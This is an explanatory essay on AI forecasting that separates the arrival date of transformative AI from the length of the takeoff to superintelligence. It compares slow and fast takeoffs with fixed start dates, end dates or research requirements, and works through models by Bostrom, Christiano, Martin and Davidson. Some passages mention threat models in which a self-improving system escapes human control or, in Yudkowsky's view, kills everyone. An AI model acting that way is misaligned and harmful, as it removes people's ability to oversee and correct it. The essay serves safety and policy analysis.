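# AI timelines and takeoff speed: what a fair comparison of slow and fast takeoff holds fixed

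## Arrival date and takeoff duration as separate quantities

An AI timeline is a forecast of how long it will be until a named level of artificial intelligence arrives. An AI takeoff is the transition from the first AI systems powerful enough to change the world to systems far beyond human ability, and takeoff speed depends on how long that transition takes. Someone who expects little to change until 2060, and then everything to change within a month, has a long timeline and a fast takeoff, while someone who expects the change to begin next year and continue for three decades has a short timeline and a slow takeoff. Both quantities affect how much time people have to make advanced AI safe and to adapt laws and institutions to it, which is probably why they are so easy to confuse.

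### Start date, end date and duration

Measuring how long a takeoff lasts requires a start point and an end point. The usual start point is transformative AI, a term from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Holden Karnofsky used the term for AI that sets off a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. A system meets his more detailed definition if it can do everything human scientists do in developing some technology that then drives such a transition. It also qualifies if it can do, at roughly the cost of hiring people, the work that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or if it is a technology with AI at its centre, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that itself drives the transition.

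The definition of transformative AI sets a high bar, which readers tend to underestimate. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Luke Muehlhauser complained that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, perhaps because they had heard so much talk of a "fourth industrial revolution". He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history and found that the change after the original industrial revolution was far larger than the changes during the Black Death and both world wars.

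Takeoff ends at superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain that matters. Transformative AI can fall far short of that. One of Open Philanthropy's examples is a system that reads the scientific literature, comes up with hypotheses and designs experiments to test them. Such a system could speed up research as much as the Scientific Revolution did and still be worse than people at many other things.

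Write S for the start date, the number of years from today until the first transformative AI (zero, if one thinks it is already here). Write E for the end date, the number of years from today until superintelligence, and D for the duration of the takeoff. Then

E = S + D

If transformative AI is six years away and the takeoff lasts three years, superintelligence is nine years away. Any two of these numbers determine the third, so a forecaster who expects superintelligence in nine years and a three-year takeoff is implicitly predicting transformative AI in six. But this arithmetic doesn't tie the arrival date of transformative AI to the length of the takeoff, so a change in one may or may not come with a change in the other.

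Real forecasts are usually probabilities. In 2016, Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. Since S + D = E in every possible future, the averages of S and D add up to the average of E. Medians, which forecasters quote more often, need not add up this way.

"Timeline" is ambiguous because it can refer to S, the arrival of transformative AI, or E, the arrival of superintelligence. If two people both have "ten-year timelines" but one means S and the other means E, their forecasts differ by the whole length of the takeoff.

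### Bostrom's clock and Christiano's test

People argued about takeoff before either definition existed. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, debated it on a blog. Yudkowsky defended what people later called a "hard takeoff" or "foom", in which a single system improves so quickly that the rest of the world can no longer control it. Hanson doubted that one project could pull so far ahead of all the others. But even this "slow" side of the debate allowed for rapid change. As Barnett's *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020) points out, Hanson thought machine intelligence might make the economy double within months.

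Bostrom defined takeoff as the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence and sorted takeoffs by how long the passage takes. A slow one lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, regards these categories as close to common usage. Bostrom's start and end points differ slightly from the ones above. His takeoff may start later than S, because AI can be transformative before it matches people across the board. It also ends later, at what he called strong superintelligence, a level far above the combined intellect of present-day humanity. Which milestones to use is a separate dispute.

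His argument about speed rests on a simple equation, which *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, sets out:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected effort to rise once AI reached human level, at first because success would attract money and attention, and later because the AI would be doing most of the work of improving itself. He expected recalcitrance to hold steady or fall. Since the rate of improvement is optimization power divided by recalcitrance, growth would accelerate. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, without ruling out a slow one. One objection in the discussion of *Superintelligence 6* is that developers would have used up some of the easy gains he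 had in mind, such as buying more hardware or having the AI read the whole internet, before AI reached human level. Even if that objection is right, the argument concerns D, because it covers only what happens after AI reaches human level. It doesn't depend on whether human-level AI is two years away or two hundred.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who succeeded Hanson as the leading gradualist, proposed a test in 2018 based on economic growth instead of levels of intelligence. A takeoff is slow if "a complete 4 year interval in which world output doubles" comes before "the first 1 year interval in which world output doubles", and similarly if an eight-year doubling comes before a two-year one. Any other path to a one-year doubling is a fast takeoff. The four years must be over before the one-year doubling starts. Otherwise almost any growing economy would pass, because the four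 years that end with a one-year doubling also contain a doubling. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* adds a "no takeoff" category for people who think world output will never double in a year.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blogger's account of a later debate, world output now doubles about every 25 years, or grows a little under 3% a year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year takes 100%. Christiano predicted that the world would spend some time growing at about 19% a year before it reached 100%, but he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

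A takeoff can pass this test and still be short. The discussion of *A slow takeoff might still look fast* includes an example in which AI can do any work people do, so world output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The table adds the assumption that human output grows by 3% a year, and sets it at 100 in the year when AI catches up.

| Year | AI output | Human output | World output | Growth over the year |
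|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 89 | 90 | |
| 1 | 4 | 92 | 95 | 6% |
| 2 | 11 | 94 | 105 | 11% |
| 3 | 33 | 97 | 130 | 24% |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 53% |
| 5 | 300 | 103 | 403 | 102% |

(Figures are rounded, so some rows do not quite add up.) World output more than doubles over the first four years and then doubles again in the fifth, so this is a slow takeoff by Christiano's definition. Yet AI goes from about a tenth of the economy to about three quarters of it in three years. The classification is also sensitive to AI's growth rate. If AI output quadrupled every year instead of tripling, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI output was only about half of human output. By then the world economy would have grown by about two thirds over the preceding four years, less than a doubling, so the takeoff would count as fast. I doubt many people living through the two cases would notice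 the difference.

### Duration and smoothness

Christiano's "slow" depends largely on the shape of the curve, which has encouraged people to say "slow" when they mean "without jumps". "Smooth" is a clearer word for a takeoff in which capability rises without jumps, and "sharp" for one in which it rises with them. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* describes a similar idea, "continuous takeoff", in which AI develops roughly as one would have expected from extrapolating past progress. This idea draws on the researcher Katja Grace's way of measuring a jump by how many years of progress at the old rate would have produced the same improvement. A jump worth ten years of past progress can happen in an afternoon, so the years used to measure sharpness are not the years counted in D.

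A smooth takeoff can be very short. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares it to the side of Mount Everest, which is continuous but extremely steep. The post discusses a forecast from researcher Tom Davidson's model in which AI goes from 20% of human jobs to all of them in about three years, without a sudden jump. The blog's account of the Yudkowsky debate gives a starker example, an AI whose "effective IQ" starts at 0.1 and triples every year. Although the rate of progress is constant, the year it goes from 5 to 15 brings a minor paper about a benchmark, while the year it goes from 66 to 200 transforms society.

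Smooth progress does not determine the start date either. Suppose developers can reach superintelligence just by using more computation to train the same kind of system. Suppose also that the first transformative AI takes 3 × 10^33 arithmetic operations to train and superintelligence takes 10^34. If the largest training run grows about 3.3-fold each year, the takeoff lasts about one year. If the largest run today uses 10^28 operations, a figure chosen only to simplify the arithmetic, S is about ten and a half years and E about eleven and a half. The timeline is long and the takeoff short, even though progress is smooth throughout.

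Ten years later in the same example, S has shrunk to six months, while D is still one year. A long timeline becomes a short one simply because time passes, but the expected length of the takeoff changes only if people learn something new about it or do something that alters it.

A slow takeoff can also follow a sudden arrival. One discovery might take AI past the transformative threshold almost overnight, and the next obstacle might then delay further progress for twenty years.

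### The four combinations

There is no agreed cutoff between "short" and "long." Some people call a takeoff slow if it lasts more than six months, others only if it lasts more than ten years. "Long timelines" can mean that nothing dramatic happens for five years, or for the rest of the century. It is safest to treat these words as relative and to say which milestone a timeline refers to, which in the table is the start date.

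| | Slow takeoff (large D) | Fast takeoff (small D) |
|---|---|---|
| **Short timeline (small S)** | Today's methods produce transformative AI within a few years, but the need for new chip factories, power plants and robots spreads the rest of the climb over two decades. | Within a few years AI takes over the work of AI research, and superintelligence follows in months. |
| **Long timeline (large S)** | AI stays a modest tool until the 2060s, then remakes the economy over a couple of generations. | Today's methods stall, and decades later somebody finds a new kind of AI that goes from barely useful to superintelligent in weeks. |

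There are arguments for all four combinations of timeline and takeoff speed. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has favoured a short timeline with a slow takeoff, and *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (2023) sets out the case for it. A long timeline with a fast takeoff makes sense if the real breakthrough is still to come. *Foom and Doom 1* describes a future type of AI that does not learn mainly by imitating people, and for which becoming relevant at all is only slightly easier than becoming superintelligent. The takeoff would then be short, however late it began. A critic in the discussion of that essay replied that developers could probably combine the new type with existing language models, which would lengthen the takeoff. The critic also pointed out that a thirty-page guide could convey the core of modern language models, yet the field needed years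 to get from there to present systems.

Superintelligence can arrive late even if the timeline to transformative AI is short. If transformative AI arrives in three years and the takeoff lasts twenty, superintelligence is 23 years away. If transformative AI takes twenty years and the takeoff lasts six months, superintelligence is 20.5 years away, two and a half years sooner despite the longer timeline.

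People who accept these definitions still disagree about whether a slow takeoff leaves more time to prepare. The common view is that it does. Astral Codex Ten argues that a slow takeoff gives people a chance to test systems slightly below human level and bring governments on board, while a fast one requires the theory to be ready in advance. But Christiano, who thinks a slow takeoff is more likely, has also argued that it brings powerful AI sooner. The time left before superintelligence, E, is S plus D. A slower takeoff has a larger D, but the definitions don't specify what happens to S.

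## Comparing takeoffs with the start date or the end date fixed

Suppose that in a slow world, transformative AI arrives two years from now and superintelligence two years after that. In a fast world, the takeoff between them lasts only one year. Which world leaves more time to prepare also depends on when the fast takeoff starts. It could start two years from now, as the slow one does, and end a year earlier, or it could start three years from now and end at the same time as the slow one.

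| | Years before the takeoff (S) | Years during the takeoff (D) | Total (E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow takeoff | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Fast takeoff, same start date | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Fast takeoff, same end date | 3 | 1 | 4 |

If the start date is the same, the slow world has one more year before superintelligence. The two worlds then differ in the fourth year from now, which comes after superintelligence in the fast world but before it in the slow one. If the end date is the same, both worlds have the same amount of time before superintelligence, but the slow world has one year less before the takeoff. They then differ in the third year, when people in the slow world are already living with transformative AI and people in the fast world are still waiting for it.

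These round numbers aren't far from what some forecasters expect. Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox of the 80,000 Hours podcast report that Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team at the AI Futures Project forecasts AI progress, has a median of the end of 2028 for the full automation of AI research and development, which he counts as the start of the takeoff. His colleague Eli Lifland measures the takeoff's length from the full automation of coding. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), he gave a 30% chance of reaching superintelligence less than a year after that point, and a 60% chance of reaching it in less than three years.

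### The break-even rule

A year during the takeoff need not be worth the same as a year before it. It could be worth more, because researchers would have the powerful systems in front of them, or less, because too much would be happening at once. Let w be the number of years before the takeoff that one year during it is worth. Then the total amount of preparation is

P = S + w · D

which comes to 2 + 2w in the slow world. In the fast world it is 2 + w if the start date is the same and 3 + w if the end date is the same.

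| Value of w | P, slow takeoff | P, fast takeoff, same start | P, fast takeoff, same end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 22 | 12 | 13 |

When w is 0.5, the slow takeoff gives more preparation than a fast one with the same start date, but less than a fast one with the same end date. The value of 10 for w comes from a commenter on *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, who thought time during the takeoff was worth ten times as much for alignment research as time before it. When w is that high, it hardly matters which date one fixes.

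There is no need to fix either date exactly. Suppose that making the takeoff one year shorter moves the end date k years later, where a negative k means that the end comes earlier. The end date becomes E + k and the duration becomes D − 1, so the start date becomes

(E + k) − (D − 1) = S + 1 + k

and the preparation in the fast world is

S + 1 + k + w · (D − 1)

Subtracting this from S + w · D leaves w − (1 + k). The slow takeoff therefore gives more preparation when

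w > 1 + k

Compared with the slower takeoff, the faster one has one less year of takeoff, worth w, and 1 + k more years before takeoff, each worth 1. Here k is how many years later superintelligence arrives in the fast world. If both takeoffs start on the same date, k = −1, so the faster one gains no years before takeoff and the slower one is better for any positive w. If both end on the same date, k = 0, and the slower one is better only if w is greater than 1. If superintelligence came six months earlier in the fast world, k would be −0.5 and the two would be equally good at w = 0.5.

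k could also fall outside this range. If superintelligence came later in the fast world, perhaps because researchers had less help from AI, k would be positive and w would have to be even higher. If k were below −1, the fast takeoff would also begin earlier than the slow one, and the slow takeoff would give more preparation even if the years during it were worthless.

The rule assumes that a year of takeoff is worth the same in both worlds (w is constant) and that every year within a period counts equally. Both assumptions are doubtful. A fast takeoff fits into one year the changes that a slow one spreads over two. If AI speeds up safety research as much as it speeds up everything else, one year of the fast takeoff might be worth two years of the slow one. The slow world would then have no advantage even with the start fixed, and with the end fixed it would be a year behind.

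Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord give a reason to expect the opposite in an article for the Global Priorities Project. They argue that a slow takeoff would give concern about AI time to spread through society, as concern about climate change has. That could lead to perhaps hundreds of times as much safety work as people had done before. If so, each year of a long takeoff is more useful for safety than a year of a short one. They also call today's safety work near-sighted, because nobody knows quite what form advanced AI will take. This suggests the years just before the takeoff are more useful than earlier ones, a difference the formula leaves out.

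A growing safety field makes takeoff speed matter more but doesn't change either break-even value. Suppose the amount of work doubles each year, from 1 unit to 2, 4 and 8. If the start date is fixed, the slow world's extra year raises its total from 7 units to 15. If the end date is fixed, both worlds have 15 units, and w must still exceed 1 for the slow world to come out ahead.

P also leaves out how much there is to prepare for. For example, a longer takeoff might bring more companies and governments into the race, and the extra time might not make up for that.

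### Fixing the start date

Most discussions of takeoff fix the start date, often implicitly. The usual definitions, such as those in *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, make it natural to choose an arrival date first and then argue about what happens after it.

In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Ajeya Cotra supposes that in mid-2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, robotics and spacecraft. She then measures each calendar year's progress in physical technology by how many years it would have taken at the pace of the last two decades.

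On the fast view, AI improves its own software so quickly that it becomes vastly superhuman within months, while physical technology barely changes. Inventions that would have taken people centuries then arrive in the following months, or even days. On the slow view, AI cannot improve that quickly until machines have also automated the physical side of AI production, so progress accelerates more gradually. The world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that most people who are sceptical of the danger expect neither, and instead think automated science would speed up research modestly or merely keep it from slowing down.

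Since all three views start from the same date, they can differ only in what follows it. This makes the comparison useful for questions about power and policy after the first milestone. Cotra points out that if a six-month lead in AI turns into a lead of centuries in weapons, the leading country could probably impose its will on all the others. If automated science raises the growth rate only slightly, a six-month lead matters very little. The exact year of the milestone has almost no bearing on how much a lead matters, so it makes sense to hold the year fixed.

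But the years before the shared start date may differ between the two worlds. On Cotra's slow view, physical technology is already speeding up before mid-2028, while on the fast view there is little visible change until afterward. A government in the slow world would therefore have had more warning by that date. The formula for P counts the S years equally in both worlds, so it does not include this difference. Cotra also says in a footnote that she fixed the date only for illustration, and that a slower takeoff probably goes with a later start.

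Forecasters fix the start date for a more practical reason. It lets them estimate one uncertain quantity at a time. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) assumed that a "superhuman coder" would arrive in March 2027. A superhuman coder is an AI that matches the best human coders on AI research tasks and is fast and cheap enough to run in large numbers. They also assumed that the computing power used for training would not grow after that date. Their median date for superintelligence was April 2028, and their 80% range ran from June 2027 to some time after 2100, so the takeoff could last anywhere from three months to more than seventy years.

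The April 2028 date for superintelligence assumes a superhuman coder in March 2027, as in their scenario *AI 2027*. It is not the date when they expected superintelligence, and Lifland's own median for the superhuman coder at the time was 2030. Their one-year takeoff also can't simply be attached to a different start date, because the early date was part of their reason for expecting the next step to be quick. They argued that most obstacles that could keep AI from becoming a top researcher in 2027 would also have kept it from becoming a superhuman coder by then. Someone who expects the superhuman coder in 2040 would need a new estimate of the takeoff that follows.

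The AI Futures Model, later work by the same group, forecasts both the start date and the takeoff with one set of equations. In its simulations, shorter timelines tend to go with faster takeoffs. One measure of takeoff speed is how the doubling time of AI's boost to research changes from one doubling to the next, counting only improvements in AI's judgement about which experiments to run. In the group's earlier forecast, each doubling typically took about 70% as long as the one before. Doubling times shrank at least that fast in 17% of all simulations, and in 35% of those that reached a superhuman coder in 2027. Part of the reason is that if automation speeds up research a lot, it does so both before and after the start date. The forecasters also built in some of the correlation by linking how fast AI improves at coding to how fast it improves at choosing experiments.

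In the running example, this pattern might mean that the fast takeoff begins after a year and a half instead of two years. Superintelligence would then arrive after two and a half years, and k would be −1.5. The fixed-start comparison would understate the slow world's advantage. Kokotajlo, however, wasn't sure that the correlation was right. He thought that if AI takes a long time to arrive, a vast amount of computing power will have piled up by then, and the first methods to succeed will probably use it inefficiently. The takeoff could then be extremely fast because it came late. In that case k is above −1 and a fixed start flatters the slow takeoff. (Both arguments are about which futures are likely to go together. They don't tell us what would happen to the start date if somebody deliberately slowed the takeoff down.)

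Sometimes the takeoff forecast changes while the start date hardly moves. In its *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the AI Futures Project began to account for the time developers need to retrain models before they can benefit from new algorithms. This made the modelled takeoff somewhat slower, although the group's overall timelines became slightly shorter. Retraining time matters most when new algorithms are arriving very quickly, so it should affect the takeoff more than the years before it. A fixed start date is therefore a good approximation for this kind of bottleneck.

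A fixed start date also suits decisions that people make shortly before takeoff. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. As Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes it, the scenario starts much like *AI 2027*, and the two governments agree on joint rules in the late 2020s, when an intelligence explosion is already close. In the mid-2030s they pause AI development at the level of the most brilliant people and use that AI to work on alignment. Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development would take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year."

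Most of the ten years this plan adds come after AI becomes transformative. If all ten do, P rises by 10w, so the plan's value depends heavily on how well people use time during the takeoff. According to the group's forecasts, by the late 2020s it would be too late to add many years before the takeoff. Once transformative AI exists, S is zero and the start date can't move, so the only comparison left is between takeoffs with the same start date.

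When the takeoff is still far off, fixing the start date makes a slow takeoff look easier to defend than it is. Cotton-Barratt and Ord begin their comparison when AI reaches roughly human level, and they don't discuss when that will be. They conclude that people should generally push towards a slow takeoff. With the start date fixed, almost any value of w would support that conclusion. It would probably also hold with the end date fixed, but only because their estimate of hundreds of times more safety work implies a very high w.

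They also recommend that technical safety researchers focus on fast takeoffs, because less safety work will happen in those worlds and each extra contribution will matter more. This advice depends more on which date is held fixed. If the end date is fixed and w is 1, the fast world gets as much preparation as the slow one, so this reason for focusing on it no longer applies.

### Fixing the end date

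Christiano's 2018 case for gradual takeoff used a different reference point. He wrote that the main disagreement was about what happens before superintelligence, and that a slow takeoff therefore seems to mean that AI has "a larger impact on the world, sooner." "Sooner" makes sense if one counts back from superintelligence. In the running example, AI begins to transform the slow world two years before superintelligence and the fast world one year before it. This is true whichever date one fixes, because a slow takeoff is longer by definition.

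The claim is no longer true by definition when we count forward from today. Transformative AI arrives sooner in the slow world if the end date is fixed, after two years rather than three, but it arrives at the same time in both worlds if the start date is fixed. In general, the slow world gets transformative AI first only if 1 + k is positive.

Yudkowsky criticized the phrase on these grounds in an exchange with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). He called it disingenuous because people who believe in slow takeoff usually expect AI's large effects to come later than he does, counting from the present. He also objected that the moment when superintelligence becomes reachable isn't fixed, because it depends on what one believes about how AI's abilities grow. On the graph he considered correct, the slow curve begins to rise a little before the fast one peaks, and it peaks later.

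As an invented example, suppose the fast takeoff happens three years from now and is over within days, while the slow one begins three months earlier and lasts two years, ending four years and nine months from now. Preparation is then 3 in the fast world, ignoring those few days, and 2.75 + 2w in the slow one. The slow world gets more preparation if w is above one eighth. For a takeoff as abrupt as the one Yudkowsky expects, his graph is nearly a fixed-start comparison, and it favours the slow world far more than a fixed-end comparison does.

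Yudkowsky is right that Christiano's sentence can mislead a reader who counts from today. Fixing the end date is still useful, because much of their disagreement is about what the last few years before superintelligence will be like. Christiano expects superintelligence to emerge in a world where AI has already caused upheaval and growth has already accelerated. Yudkowsky mainly expects the economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone. If we line up the two scenarios at the end, we can compare what evidence, tools and laws people would have one or two years before superintelligence without first agreeing on the calendar date.

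Fixing the end date is also a good way to find out how much someone values time during the takeoff. Both worlds get four years in the running example, so anyone who prefers the slow takeoff has to explain why the third year is better spent with transformative AI than without it. With a fixed start date, they might prefer the slow takeoff only because it gives them an extra year.

The weakness of fixing the end date is that a takeoff one year shorter then has to begin exactly one year later, and there is usually no reason why it would. An exception is the earlier example of steadily growing training runs, in which the first transformative AI takes 3 × 10^33 operations to train and arrives about a year before superintelligence. If it took only 10^33 operations, it would arrive almost two years before superintelligence. The takeoff would be slower because it started earlier, and the end date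 would stay the same.

But that works only because training runs keep growing at the same rate regardless of what AI can do. If transformative AI helps to design better chips or training methods, the slow world, which gets it a year earlier, also gets an extra year of that help. The slow takeoff would then end before the fast one, making k positive, and the slow world would come out ahead only if a year during the takeoff were worth more than a year before it.

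## Comparing takeoffs with the required research fixed

A takeoff might be short because superintelligence is easier to build than people expected, so little work remains once AI becomes transformative. It might also be short because transformative AI is harder to build, so people have already done most of the work by the time it arrives. A comparison that fixes only a date mixes the two cases. One can isolate the second case by fixing the research requirement, which is all the research and computing power needed to get from today's AI to superintelligence.

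The difficulty gap is the part of the required research that lies between the first transformative AI and superintelligence. The gap is wide in a slow takeoff, where AI becomes transformative while much of the research is still ahead, and narrow in a fast one. Since the total is the same in both cases, a narrower gap means more research before the takeoff.

### How early AI brings superintelligence closer

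Developers in the slow world need less research to reach transformative AI, so they reach it sooner and can use it for the remaining research. Astral Codex Ten imagines the programming assistant Codex doing 1% of the work of creating a new AI, and more advanced systems doing 5% or 50%. If AI does half of the work, the human researchers can all move to the other half, and the work takes half the time or less.

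AI that does valuable work also attracts investment, which pays for larger training runs and more researchers. It can help design better chips, which makes computing power cheaper. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a set of slides on Tom Davidson's model, shows these effects as loops that begin and end with better AI. In the fast world, people have to do most of the same research before any of this help exists, so they work at the old pace for longer and superintelligence arrives later.

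Christiano (2018) states the conclusion in a heading of *Takeoff speeds*, "Slower takeoff means faster progress." The sentence under it, about AI having a larger impact sooner, is a weaker claim, because AI could transform medicine or transport without speeding up AI research. He supplied the missing step when replying to people who expect AI to improve itself explosively. He argued that before AI radically speeds up AI development, it will speed it up significantly, and before that, slightly. In the fast takeoff he describes, economic growth jumps from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. A world that skips the years at 30% also loses the research that AI would have done in them.

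In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, a short post that accompanied the essay, Christiano gave two premises for expecting those intermediate years. The first is that a worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, and the second is that a somewhat worse version of human-level AI would have almost as large an impact. He thought this kind of argument had a great track record in the history of technology, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. Yudkowsky, who had objected to the word "sooner", also rejected the second premise.

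That dispute is about whether we live in a slow-takeoff or a fast-takeoff world. If AI just short of the threshold is about as useful to researchers as a chimpanzee, the difficulty gap is narrow and the takeoff is fast. Superintelligence could still be far off, because people may need a long time to reach the threshold on their own. Someone can therefore reject Christiano's premises and still accept that, if both worlds require the same amount of research, the slow-takeoff world would reach superintelligence first.

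### Six steps of research

Suppose superintelligence takes a million times as much effective compute to train as today's best AI. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, so an algorithm that gets the same result from half as many operations doubles it. A million-fold increase is six tenfold steps. Suppose also that developers complete one step a year before AI becomes transformative and two a year afterwards, because AI is helping them.

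In the slow takeoff of the running example, the gap is four steps, and they need two years for the first two steps and two more for the other four. In the fast takeoff, the gap is two steps, and they need four years to reach transformative AI and one more to reach superintelligence. The fast takeoff is a year shorter than the slow one but ends a year later, so k = 1.

| | Years before the takeoff (S) | Years during it (D) | Total (E) | Steps before + during | Research requirement |
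|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow takeoff | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 + 4 | 6 steps |
| Fast, same start date | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 + 2 | 4 steps |
| Fast, same end date | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 + 2 | 5 steps |
| Fast, same research | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 + 2 | 6 steps |

The last column shows that the fast worlds differ in how much effective compute superintelligence requires. At these rates of progress, the fast takeoff with the same start date covers only four steps in all, so superintelligence there requires a hundred times less effective compute than in the slow world. With the same end date, it requires ten times less. Anyone who fixes the start date at these rates is therefore, probably unintentionally, comparing a slow takeoff with a world in which superintelligence is much easier to build.

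With the same research requirement, total preparation is 2 + 2w in the slow world and 4 + w in the fast world, where w is the value of a year during the takeoff relative to a year before it. The slow takeoff therefore gives more preparation only if w exceeds 2. For example, if w is 1, the totals are 4 in the slow world and 5 in the fast world. If w is 10, they are 22 and 14.

The threshold of 2 is the same number as the speed-up from AI, and this holds more generally. Let m be how many times faster research moves during the takeoff than before it. One year of takeoff then covers as much research as m years before it. To make the takeoff a year shorter without changing the requirement, people have to do that year's research in advance, which takes them m years. The takeoff loses one year and the period before it gains m, so

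k = m − 1

and the break-even rule w > 1 + k becomes

w > m

If AI doesn't speed up research, m is 1 and the end date doesn't change, as in the earlier example of steadily growing training runs. A fixed start date would require m to be zero, which would mean that research stopped when the takeoff began and superintelligence never came. So with constant rates and a fixed research requirement, a narrower gap always makes the takeoff start later.

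m can also be less than 1. Governments or companies might become alarmed by transformative AI and deliberately slow its development. If research during the takeoff ran at half its earlier pace in both worlds, k would be −0.5, and the slow takeoff would give more preparation whenever w was above 0.5. For the slow takeoff to have any trouble with the end date, AI research has to be moving faster once transformative AI exists.

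If research toward superintelligence moves faster during takeoff than in ordinary years, a slow takeoff allows more preparation only if preparation speeds up by a larger factor than the research does. This condition is hard to meet. A technical safety team with the same AI tools as everybody else might barely keep up with the research. Legislatures probably would not, because AI does little to speed up most of their work, although some may not act until they have seen transformative AI.

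"The same research" can also mean safety research. Suppose that safety researchers produce one unit of work a year before the takeoff and, thanks to AI, two units a year during it. Suppose also that both worlds produce six units in total. The slow world produces two before the takeoff and four during it, while the fast world produces four before and two during, so the work differs only in timing. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that time during the takeoff is more valuable than time before it. If each unit of late work is more useful than a unit of early work, the slow world is better off. Someone who thinks that safety needs long theoretical groundwork would prefer the fast one.

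### Martin's model of gradual self-improvement

The six-step example has AI's help switch on at a single moment. Sammy Martin's *Modelling Continuous Progress* (2020) lets it build up gradually, starting from Bostrom's ratio of optimization power to recalcitrance. Write I for the intelligence of the system. If people apply a constant effort c, and recalcitrance falls in proportion as intelligence rises (so that it equals 1/I), then

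dI/dt = c · I

which is ordinary exponential growth. If the system can also devote all of its own intelligence to the work, the total effort is c + I, and the equation becomes

dI/dt = c · I + I²

Under this second equation, intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time. Real machines could not do this, but the equation still describes runaway growth in simplified form.

In Bostrom's scenario, the world switches from the first equation to the second when the system reaches the level of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Martin replaced the switch with a factor f that rises smoothly from 0 to 1:

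dI/dt = c · I + f(I) · I²

f(I) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d · (I − I_AGI)))

The function f is a logistic curve, the S-shape that often describes the spread of a technology. It gives the share of the system's intelligence that can go into improving the system, and it equals one half at the AGI level, I_AGI. The parameter d sets how steep the curve is. If d is very large, the share is close to zero below the AGI level and close to one above it, which is Bostrom's jump. If d is small, systems well short of AGI already contribute a little to their own improvement.

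With d = 0.5, Martin's simulation reached AGI at t = 1.5 (in arbitrary units), but with a discontinuity it did so only after t = 2. The AGI level is the same in every run, so each run requires the same amount of progress, but the runs differ in how much help is available before AGI.

For instance, the equation gives both figures if c is 1, the AGI level is 4 and the system starts at 0.5. Getting from 0.5 to 4 takes three doublings. In the discontinuous world, the outside effort has to produce all three, which takes 2.08 units of time. With d = 0.5, the system's own contribution is nearly a fifth of the outside effort when I is 1, about half of it when I is 2, and twice the outside effort when the system reaches AGI, so the same three doublings take 1.49 units.

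These values also allow an estimate of k, which does not appear in Martin's post. If the takeoff begins when the system's contribution reaches a fifth of the outside effort and ends when intelligence becomes infinite in the equation, the gradual takeoff lasts 1.08 units and ends at 1.76, while the discontinuous one lasts 0.22 and ends at 2.30. The discontinuous takeoff is 0.86 units shorter and finishes 0.55 later, so k is about 0.6, and the gradual takeoff gives more preparation if w is above about 1.6. A different starting point would change the durations and therefore k, but the discontinuous takeoff would still finish later.

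Martin also tried a version with much stronger self-improvement and, on what he called an "irresponsible assumption", applied it to the real economy, which doubles about every 23 years. In the gradual scenario, the economy doubled in nine years, then in four, then in about one, which passes Christiano's test for a slow takeoff. In the discontinuous scenario, two doublings of 23 years each were followed directly by a one-year doubling. The third doubling is therefore complete after about 14 years in the gradual scenario and 47 in the discontinuous one. Martin picked these settings on his second try, so the 33-year difference is not a forecast, but it does show how long the delay can be when growth stays at the old rate because there is no early help.

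Strictly speaking, the model is about smoothness, since d controls whether AI's help arrives smoothly or in a jump. Smoother takeoffs are also longer in this model because help that builds up smoothly has to start early.

### Davidson's two-for-three trade-off

In 2023, Davidson estimated the size of the effect with a much larger model, built for Open Philanthropy. His forecasts are now mainly of historical interest. He judged that AI at the time could not readily automate even 1% of economic tasks. The median date for full automation in his simulations was 2043, but the trade-off he found does not depend on that date.

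Davidson's takeoff starts with AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and ends with AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably make the switch within a year if they made it a priority. He called the difficulty gap between the two levels the "effective FLOP gap" (a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation). It is the ratio of the effective compute needed to train AI that can perform all the tasks to the effective compute needed for AI that can perform 20% of them. His best guess was a factor of 10,000, or four tenfold steps, and he considered anything from one to eight steps plausible.

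To work out how fast developers would cross the gap, the report that Davidson wrote for Open Philanthropy breaks effective compute into three factors:

effective compute = software quality × operations per dollar × dollars spent

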